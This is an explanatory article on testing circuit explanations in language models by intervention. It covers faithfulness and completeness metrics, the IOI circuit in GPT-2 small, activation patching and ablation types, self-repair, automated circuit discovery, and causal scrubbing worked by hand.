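# Causal tests of circuit explanations as evidence that an AI model is understood

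## What is a circuit explanation, and what does it mean for one to be faithful?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as the text that goes in and comes out. One of the field's main products is the circuit explanation, a claim that a particular part of the network produces a particular behaviour and an account of what each piece of that part does. Researchers test such explanations by intervention, which means changing the activity inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

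The tests matter outside research because somebody may have to act on an explanation. Suppose a developer has halted the training of a large model over safety concerns and now wants to resume. It could offer an account of the model's inner workings as proof that it understands the model well enough to do so. A board, an auditor or a regulator would then have to judge that proof, and reading it closely would not be enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

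### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from that position and from every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the weight that position gets, and the head's output is a weighted mix of "values" from all of these positions. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The other kind of component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), applies a nonlinear transformation to the numbers at each position separately.

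Neither kind overwrites earlier work. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which all later components take their input. If we leave out some rescaling steps, the stream after the last layer is a plain sum:

final stream = token representations + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The model then converts the stream at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by *d*, the first token is *e*^*d* times as probable as the second.

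An activation is the set of numbers a component outputs while the model processes a particular input. Because every component adds to the same stream, each can influence every later one. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a subset of those components and connections claimed to produce a given behaviour.

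### Where, and what

The term "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described circuits in the vision network InceptionV1. These circuits were made of features, which are directions in the network's activations that respond to something recognisable. In one circuit, a car detector combines the outputs of detectors for wheels and windows. Work on language models has often built circuits from larger components, such as whole attention heads and MLPs.

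A circuit explanation makes two claims that need different evidence. The first, about location, is that certain components produce the behaviour and the rest do not. The second, about function, is that each of these components has a specific function, such as detecting a repeated name or copying a name to the output. If the behaviour survives when researchers disable everything outside the circuit, that supports the claim about location. It does not support the claim about function, because the test result would be the same if researchers shuffled the functions they had assigned to the components.

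Claims about function need separate tests, and some are quite demanding. Olah and colleagues studied neurons that seemed to detect curves, then built a replacement by setting its weights by hand according to their account of how the detector worked. The replacement closely mimicked the original.

### The standard example

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average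 logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the other's, was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure, and they sort the heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
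|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about "John" onto the word after it ("went") |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that copy and signal the repetition by this other route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the final word, pick up the signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
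| Name Mover | 3 | At the final word, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to, lowering the model's confidence |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are out of action |

The evidence for the heads' roles is good for the Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads, but weaker for the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. To test the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues ran the internal representation of a name through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. For the Name Movers, it was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-Inhibition heads, they replaced the activations with ones from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. This changed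 the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". For the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, they list several checks that they skipped for lack of time.

The MLPs are a bigger gap in the explanation. They all stayed active when the circuit was tested, so the test covered 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. Removing any single MLP did little harm, except for the one in the first layer. But removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so they contribute something that the explanation does not cover.

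Even so, IOI has become the field's common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI, partly because there are many earlier studies of the same circuit to compare its findings with.

### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. *F*(*M*) is the full model's average logit difference on the task, and *F*(*C*) is the same average when only the circuit *C* is working. To measure *F*(*C*), they ablate every head outside the circuit, replacing each head's activation with a value meant to remove the information it carries.

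A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model, meaning that |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. For the circuit of 26 heads, the gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. If a model has two separate mechanisms for the same job, either of which is enough to get the answer, a researcher who finds only one will report perfect faithfulness. But the behaviour will continue when that mechanism is disabled, because the other still produces it. Testing for completeness catches such cases by removing the same parts from both the circuit *C* and the model *M*. For every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small, so that the circuit and the model degrade together.

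The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the paper reports results for only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap found some subsets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The paper acknowledges that the circuit, the best known in the field, is incomplete by this test.

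Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary components. For every component *v* in the circuit, there should be some subset *K* of the other components such that removing *v* makes a large difference once *K* is gone, so that |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is high. Every component passed if we count a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference as large, which is a lenient threshold.

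A circuit can be faithful without being complete. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads with no Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their 26-head circuit. But tests on random subsets of its heads showed that it was incomplete, so choosing between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would mean choosing the worse explanation.

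One can also pass two of the three criteria without learning anything, by calling the whole model the circuit. If *C* is the whole model *M*, both gaps are zero for every *K*. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeat this point from earlier work by Lee Sharkey, who argued that a good circuit has to trade faithfulness and completeness against simplicity. So a faithfulness figure means little until one knows how much of the model the circuit contains. How small a circuit looks also depends on what one counts. The IOI circuit uses only 1.1% of the pairs of heads and token positions, but it includes 26 of the 144 heads and all the MLPs.

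### Necessity and sufficiency

Much of the literature uses a second pair of terms. A set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when only those components are working, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without them. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ performance of the full model

necessity = 1 − (performance with these components ablated ÷ performance of the full model)

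Faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues define it, measures whether a circuit is sufficient, so the 87% score doesn't measure whether the circuit is necessary. In the imaginary model with two mechanisms, each mechanism has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

The real model behaves a little like the imaginary one. Ablating all three Name Movers, the heads that write the answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. By the formula above, their necessity is about 0.05, but it would be wrong to conclude that they hardly matter in the intact model.

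Papers use "faithful" and "completeness" differently, which causes confusion. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. They also use "completeness" to mean how much of the behaviour the components account for, rather than whether the circuit degrades in step with the model.

### Faithful and merely plausible

Outside circuit research, "faithful" has a broader meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be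 worse off than with no explanation.

They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. Showing that an explanation is useful doesn't show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights that looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model works.

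*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives a real example of a plausible explanation, an account of the IOI circuit by OpenAI's language model GPT-5. The account is fluent and its outline is right, but it credits the work to Anthropic, when the authors were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also names heads 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard induction heads (the first number is the layer), an error no reader could spot from the prose. In the original paper, the two clear induction heads are 5.5 and 6.9, and Wang and colleagues describe 5.8 as "fuzzy".

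A faithfulness score compares the circuit's outputs with the model's. Concluding that the two also reason in the same way, which is faithfulness in the broader sense, requires a further premise. Jacovi and Goldberg call this premise the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They present it as something evaluators rely on, without defending it. The imaginary model with two mechanisms is a counterexample, since one mechanism alone gives the same answers as the pair. Completeness tests are meant to narrow the gap between matching outputs and matching reasoning, but they do not close it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

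Any explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness would reject every explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg instead ask for a way to say when an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" for a given use, perhaps for some tasks or some regions of the input and not others.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Examining a model's activations without intervening on them can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers often did this in the late 2010s with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property of the text, such as its grammatical structure, from the activations. Even when a probe succeeds, the information may be a by-product that no later component uses, or the probe may be responding to something else that correlates with the property. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in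 *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that probing studies often made claims without checking them causally.

A model might, for example, refuse a request because of an internal representation of toxicity, or merely because the request mentions a demographic group, which tends to occur in toxic text. Both would correlate with refusal on ordinary data, where they usually occur together. On unusual inputs where they don't, a model that responds to the mention of a group would refuse harmless requests. To tell which one causes the refusal, a researcher changes one internal quantity while holding the input fixed, and measures how much the output changes.

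In the intact model, four of the eight Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit look much like the three Name Movers. They attend to the right name, and what they write correlates with it in the same way. Someone who only watched the activations could easily put all seven heads in one group. Wang and colleagues told them apart by replacing each head's direct contribution to the output with its value from another sentence. The logit difference dropped sharply when they did this to the Name Movers, but replacing the backups' contributions had little effect until the Name Movers were ablated.

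## How do ablation and activation patching test a circuit?

Activation patching works like ablation, except that it replaces a component's activation with the one the same component had on another input. With either method, researchers measure how much the output changes.

### One patching experiment, step by step

A patching experiment starts with a clean and a corrupted prompt, two inputs alike except for the detail that decides the answer. A pair for the IOI task could be:

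- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The correct continuation is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one. Throughout, the researcher measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The test has four steps.

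1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activations of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, or one group, with the stored activation. All later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the new logit difference and compare it with the one from step 2.

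When Wang and colleagues did this to the four S-Inhibition heads, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, as described earlier. To judge the size of that change, we need to know how far it could have gone. The corrupted prompts are ordinary IOI sentences with the names exchanged, so the model should favour "John" on them by about the same 3.55. That gives

patching effect = (clean − patched) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (3.55 + 3.16) ÷ (3.55 + 3.55) ≈ 0.95

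An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it had as much effect as corrupting the whole prompt. So these four of the 144 heads pass on nearly all of the difference between the two prompts.

How the prompts differ determines what a patch tests. Wang and colleagues also took activations from sentences with the first two names in the opposite order ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). The right answer is still "Mary", but patching the same heads lowered the logit difference to −0.99. This happens because the heads signal where the first "John" stood, and the Name Movers then avoid that position, which holds "Mary" in the clean prompt. When the activations came from sentences with other random names in the same positions, the logit difference only fell to 2.45. The heads therefore pass on both the position and the identity of the repeated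 name, and the position matters more.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show that the components patching finds depend on the choice of second prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that handle the language. Neither finds components that do the same thing on both prompts. They recommend using prompts with narrow differences to explore a model one component at a time. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle and patching all the components outside it at once.

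Path patching limits a change to chosen connections, whereas an ordinary patch affects every later component that reads from the altered stream. Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure each head's direct contribution to the output, patching one head at a time while holding all the others at their clean activations. Unlike an ordinary patch, path patching can also show whether a component affects the output directly or through another component.

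### What each kind of ablation removes

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component contributes, including its usual background level | Nothing |
| Noise | The activation from a run with random noise added to the token representations | Details of the input, to a degree that depends on the noise level | Whatever survives the noise |
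| Mean | The average activation over a set of inputs | What varies across the set | What is constant across the set |
| Resample | The activation from another input in such a set | The current input's version of what varies | What is constant, plus details of the other input |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions | All information about the current input | A background level that suits the later components |

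Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value for the model. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing the head also removes that offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice and used mean ablation instead.

The information that mean ablation removes depends on which inputs are used to compute the average. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template to preserve information about grammar. A head ablated this way can still signal that a name belongs in the gap, but not which name.

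An average activation may be one that no real input produces. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resample ablation partly for this reason, because a resampled activation always comes from a real run. But resampling also brings in wrong information, such as the names from another sentence. Performance can then fall because the right information is missing or because later components use the wrong information.

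Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second kind of damage spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the activation with a constant, *a*\*, chosen to minimize prediction error. A constant carries no information about the current input, so if another ablation that also removes all this information does more damage than *a*\*, the excess is due to spoofing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, finds the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it over up to 1,000 training steps. Because this training uses task data, the constant can still encode whatever helps on average, such as a general preference for names.

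Researchers have largely stopped using noise as a corruption method. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than in the original experiments, so the corruption can fail without any warning.

### From logit differences to a score

The faithfulness score for a whole circuit is the ratio of its average logit difference, *F*(*C*), to the full model's, *F*(*M*):

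faithfulness score = *F*(*C*) ÷ *F*(*M*)

For IOI, the full model's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, at 3.10. The published 87% is the ratio of 3.10 to 3.56. The circuit makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely as "John", while the full model makes it 35 times as likely.

The score exceeds 100% if the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the ablation disables components that push against that name. The score is negative if the circuit favours the wrong name.

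This formula takes for granted that a model with everything ablated would score zero. If it would not, a better version subtracts that floor, *F*(∅), from both figures:

faithfulness score = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) ÷ (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

If the fully ablated model still had a logit difference of 3.00, because the components left running could nearly do the task alone, then a circuit at 3.10 would contribute almost nothing. Its score would drop from 87% to 0.10 ÷ 0.56, or 18%. This concern applies to IOI, where all the MLPs stayed active during the test.

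The 87% also depends on the experimental setup. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated whole heads and let each circuit head work only at its assigned positions in the sentence. Other reasonable setups give the same circuit quite different scores.

### Breaking a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

The four steps above put corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, though the term doesn't refer to random noise. Denoising instead puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the right answer. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

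The two directions can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an imaginary circuit of three components. *A* and *B* feed into *C*, and only *C* connects to the output. If *C* works as an AND gate, it needs the clean signal from both *A* and *B*. If it works as an OR gate, either one is enough. A researcher who patches one component at a time would get these results:

| Circuit | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
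|---|---|---|
| *C* = *A* AND *B* | *A*, *B* and *C* | *C* only |
| *C* = *A* OR *B* | *C* only | *A*, *B* and *C* |

In the AND circuit, corrupting *A* breaks the answer. Restoring only *A* in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because *B* is still corrupted. In the OR circuit, corrupting *A* doesn't change the answer while *B* is intact, but restoring only *A* in a corrupted run recovers it. Restoring *C* recovers the answer in both circuits because its stored activation already contains the result of everything before it.

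Denoising can therefore make a circuit look much smaller than it is. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the representations of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, so someone who relied on it could conclude that the neuron alone produces the completion.

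The choice of direction also matters when researchers test a whole circuit. They can start with a clean run and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or start with a corrupted run and restore the circuit. Both test whether the circuit reproduces the model's performance, but Miller and colleagues point out that restoring the circuit is a less strict test. The restored activations also flow into components outside the circuit, which may help produce the answer. When everything outside the circuit is corrupted, the clean signal can reach the output only through the circuit.

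### Self-repair

Transformers contain structures that behave like OR gates. The Name Movers and Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are an example, which is why ablating all three Name Movers hardly reduced the model's performance. Researchers use the term self-repair for cases where other components make up for part of the damage from an ablation. Self-repair can make an important component look minor.

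As well as the change in the backups, Wang and colleagues found that the Negative Name Movers pushed less strongly against the right answer after the ablation, and that one of them began to support it. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same repair more directly. Removing the three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their original activations to stop them responding, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85. Ordinary ablation therefore missed two thirds of the loss that occurs without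 the backups' response.

Self-repair also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a language model recalls facts, and found that knocking out one attention layer increased another layer's effect, which compensated for the loss. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was about 70% of the missing layer's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training text, and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers were imperfectly repaired, meaning that the output changed by less than the contribution the head had lost.

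Heimersheim and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that backups compensate only partly, because if they make up for 70% of a component's contribution, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. The Name Movers are a less reassuring case, since they write the answer, yet removing them causes a drop of only 5% in one study and 11% in the other. A researcher who set a threshold of, say, 15% would leave them out of the circuit.

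It is natural to picture a backup as a spare part that switches on when the main part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. On their account, some later components always push against an earlier one, in proportion to the strength of its signal. When an ablation removes the signal, the push disappears with it, and this looks like repair. They call such a component a counterweight and describe its contribution to the answer as

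*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier component's signal, which is +1 in the clean run, 0 halfway between the clean and corrupted activations, and −1 at the corrupted activation. A counterweight has a negative γ. For example, with own = 1.5 and γ = −1, it would contribute 0.5 in the intact model and 1.5 once the signal was gone, even though it still followed the same rule.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues set λ to several values in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a task of judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later units that the altered signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at λ = +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ reasonably well, which is evidence against a switch that stays off until some threshold is reached. For IOI, seven of the ten reachable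 heads followed the rule, all as counterweights, but three did not. The evidence is still narrow because the main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer.

If they are right, the size of the apparent repair depends partly on the type of ablation. Suppose a component's activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. The midpoint, 4, is λ = 0, and an average over a balanced set of prompts would fall near it. Zero is at λ = −4, well past the corrupted value at λ = −1, so zero ablation removes the signal and also pushes the component far in the opposite direction, and the counterweights respond to that larger change.

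### Turning the test into a search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, through many rounds of patching. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which applies the same test to every connection in the model. It starts with the full graph of components and edges and works backwards from the output:

1. Take an edge into the current component and replace the activation passing along it with the one from the corrupted prompt.
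2. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.
3. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next component, until none remain.

The remaining edges are the circuit, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model gives more probability to two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. People still have to work out what each remaining component does.

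ACDC did not do as well in every setting. Its results varied considerably with the choice of corrupted prompts and metric, and in one case with the order in which it visited the edges. Order might matter partly because edges can be redundant. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC can discard whichever it tests first, because the other still produces the behaviour, but it must then keep the second. The resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete.

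ACDC is also slow, because it needs a new run of the model for every edge. Attribution patching, and its version for connections, edge attribution patching, estimate the effects from a gradient instead. The gradient gives the slope of the output measure, meaning how fast the logit difference would change if an activation moved slightly from its clean value. The estimate extends that slope all the way to the corrupted value:

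estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope at the clean activation

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in the edge's activation between two prompts by the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation. When the activation is a list of numbers, each change is multiplied by its matching slope and the results are added up. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find slopes, are enough to estimate the effects of all edges.

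This approximation loses accuracy wherever the true relationship is not a straight line. Suppose the logit difference climbs from 0 to 4 as an activation goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 4. If the clean activation is 1 and the corrupted one is 0, a real patch lowers the logit difference by 4. But the slope at 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero and the search drops an essential component. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slopes at several points between the two activations. With enough points, it would estimate this effect correctly, but it requires more computation.

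Averaging slopes does not solve the problem of backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, slope and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score built from these measurements in the intact model can distinguish the two. They also compared how well different methods rank the eight IOI backups above the other heads, measured by the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

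| Method | Score for finding the backups |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Real ablation, one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with corrections (AtP\*) | 0.665 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Real ablation did no better here than most of the gradient estimates, so approximation error does not explain the missed backups. Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, which ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the Name Movers, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. A gradient version of the same comparison scored 0.938, almost as high. The test somewhat favours this before-and-after approach, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by their effect after the same removal.

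Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced the gap between the circuit's response to losing the Name Movers and the full model's, from 0.47 to 0.24. But the researcher has to know which components to remove first, and the method worked much less well beyond the IOI backups. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between its scores and the repair that heads actually performed averaged only 0.12.

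## What does causal scrubbing test that ablation does not?

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests the explanation's claim about where the computation happens, but not its claims about what each component does. Causal scrubbing tests both, because it also intervenes inside the circuit. If the explanation implies that a component should produce the same result on two inputs, researchers replace the component's activation on one input with its activation on the other. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before, however many of these swaps they make at once.

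### The hypothesis in formal terms

The method comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, requires researchers to turn an explanation into a hypothesis with three parts:

- *G* is a graph of the model's computation. Researchers may redraw it, for example by merging components or splitting one into several terms, as long as it still gives the same output on every input in the dataset.
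- *I* is a second graph that people can read. Its nodes compute simple features of the input.
- *c* is a map that pairs each node of *I* with a different node of *G*. Wherever two nodes of *I* share an edge, the matching nodes of *G* must share one too.

The hypothesis treats any component of *G* without a partner in *I* as irrelevant to the behaviour. The map pairs up nodes, but it doesn't specify which activation stands for which value of a feature. The test therefore checks that a component's activations are interchangeable between any two inputs that give its matching node in *I* the same value, which is a weaker claim than "this component represents this feature".

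For example, a toy model adapted from one of Redwood's receives three numbers and has to answer whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Components *A*, *B* and *C* each read all three numbers and pass their results to *D*, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that *A* checks the first number, *B* checks the second, and *D* answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Nothing in *I* corresponds to *C*.

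### The algorithm, worked by hand

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for scoring. Say the input is (5, 6, 7), so the answer is "yes".
2. Start at the output and work backwards. *D* should answer "yes" here, so draw another input on which it should also answer "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For each component that feeds *D* and has a claimed role, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on that role. *A* should find that 8 is greater than 3, so any input with a first number above 3 is allowed, such as (4, 1, 9). *B* should find that 0 is not greater than 3, so (2, 3, 6) is allowed.
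4. For components without a role, use a random input. *C* runs on (1, 7, 2). If several such components feed the same node, they share one random input.
5. Do the same for whatever feeds *A* and *B*. Only the first number should matter to *A*, so it keeps the 4 and takes the other two numbers from a random input, (0, 5, 5). It therefore runs on (4, 5, 5). *B* keeps the 3, takes the rest from (9, 2, 1), and runs on (9, 3, 1).
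6. Run the model forwards with these activations. *A* finds that 4 is greater than 3, *B* finds that 3 is not, and *D* answers "yes", which matches the answer from step 1.
7. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

In this run the model never processes the reference input. It computes its answer from a mix of other inputs that should be equivalent to the reference input, and the answer is still correct because the hypothesis is correct.

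If the researchers had mixed up *A* and *B*, they would have claimed that *A* checks the second number and *B* the first. With the same draws, *A* would be given (2, 3, 6) in step 3 and *B* would be given (4, 1, 9). In step 5, *A* would keep only the second number and run on (0, 3, 5), while *B* would keep only the first and run on (4, 2, 1). But *A* actually checks the first number, 0, and *B* checks the second, 2, so both checks fail and *D* wrongly answers "no". Other draws would sometimes give the right answer by luck, but on average the model would do worse. An ordinary ablation of *C*, the only component outside the circuit, would give the same result for both explanations.

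### Loss recovered

Researchers usually score the scrubbed model by its loss, a measure of prediction error. For each input, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Loss recovered places the scrubbed model's average loss between two reference points:

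loss recovered = (*L*(baseline) − *L*(scrubbed)) ÷ (*L*(baseline) − *L*(model))

The 100% reference point is the unchanged model's loss. For the 0% point, Redwood's researchers usually shuffle the correct answers among the inputs and measure the model's loss against the shuffled answers. This corresponds to a hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input.

The score is negative if swapping activations makes the model perform worse than the baseline. It exceeds 100% if the swaps happen to disable something that was harming the model's predictions, so that its loss falls below the original. With a baseline loss of 0.213 and an original loss of 0.160, a scrubbed loss of 0.150 would give 0.063 ÷ 0.053, or 119%. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues warn that the percentage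 isn't very meaningful as a fraction. They use it to compare hypotheses.

### A model that checks brackets

Redwood's first study used a very small transformer, with three layers of two attention heads each. The model had to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets was balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. It was right on 99.99% of randomly generated strings.

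The researchers had already studied this model by other means and believed it performs two checks. The first tests whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second reads from right to left and keeps a running depth, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. If the depth ever falls below zero, the string is unbalanced. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second, because its last bracket takes the depth to −1.

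In their hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 perform the count check and head 2.1 performs the depth check. (They number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.) They later corrected this hypothesis, then added claims about where each head gets its information.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
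| 1.0 and 2.0 check the count, 2.1 checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adding how 2.1 gets its information instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adding both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The most detailed hypothesis has the lowest score. More detail allows more swaps, and each swap can expose an error. For a single prediction, the last version combines activations from up to 51 different inputs. Head 2.1 is especially sensitive to this mixing because it responds to a failure at any position in the string. If one of the 40 or so inputs drawn for those positions carries even a slight sign of imbalance, the head can wrongly signal that a balanced string is unbalanced.

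These scores look better than they are because the baseline is so bad. With shuffled answers, the model is often confidently wrong, which produces a very high loss. About 26% of the strings in the dataset were balanced. Simply giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would produce a loss of about 0.57 and a score of 87%. The most detailed hypothesis scores worse than this, although its accuracy of 82% beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". Redwood's researchers chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, including its confidence in them. But with this baseline, 72% loss recovered is not evidence that 72% of the model's ability has been explained.

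### Induction in a small language model

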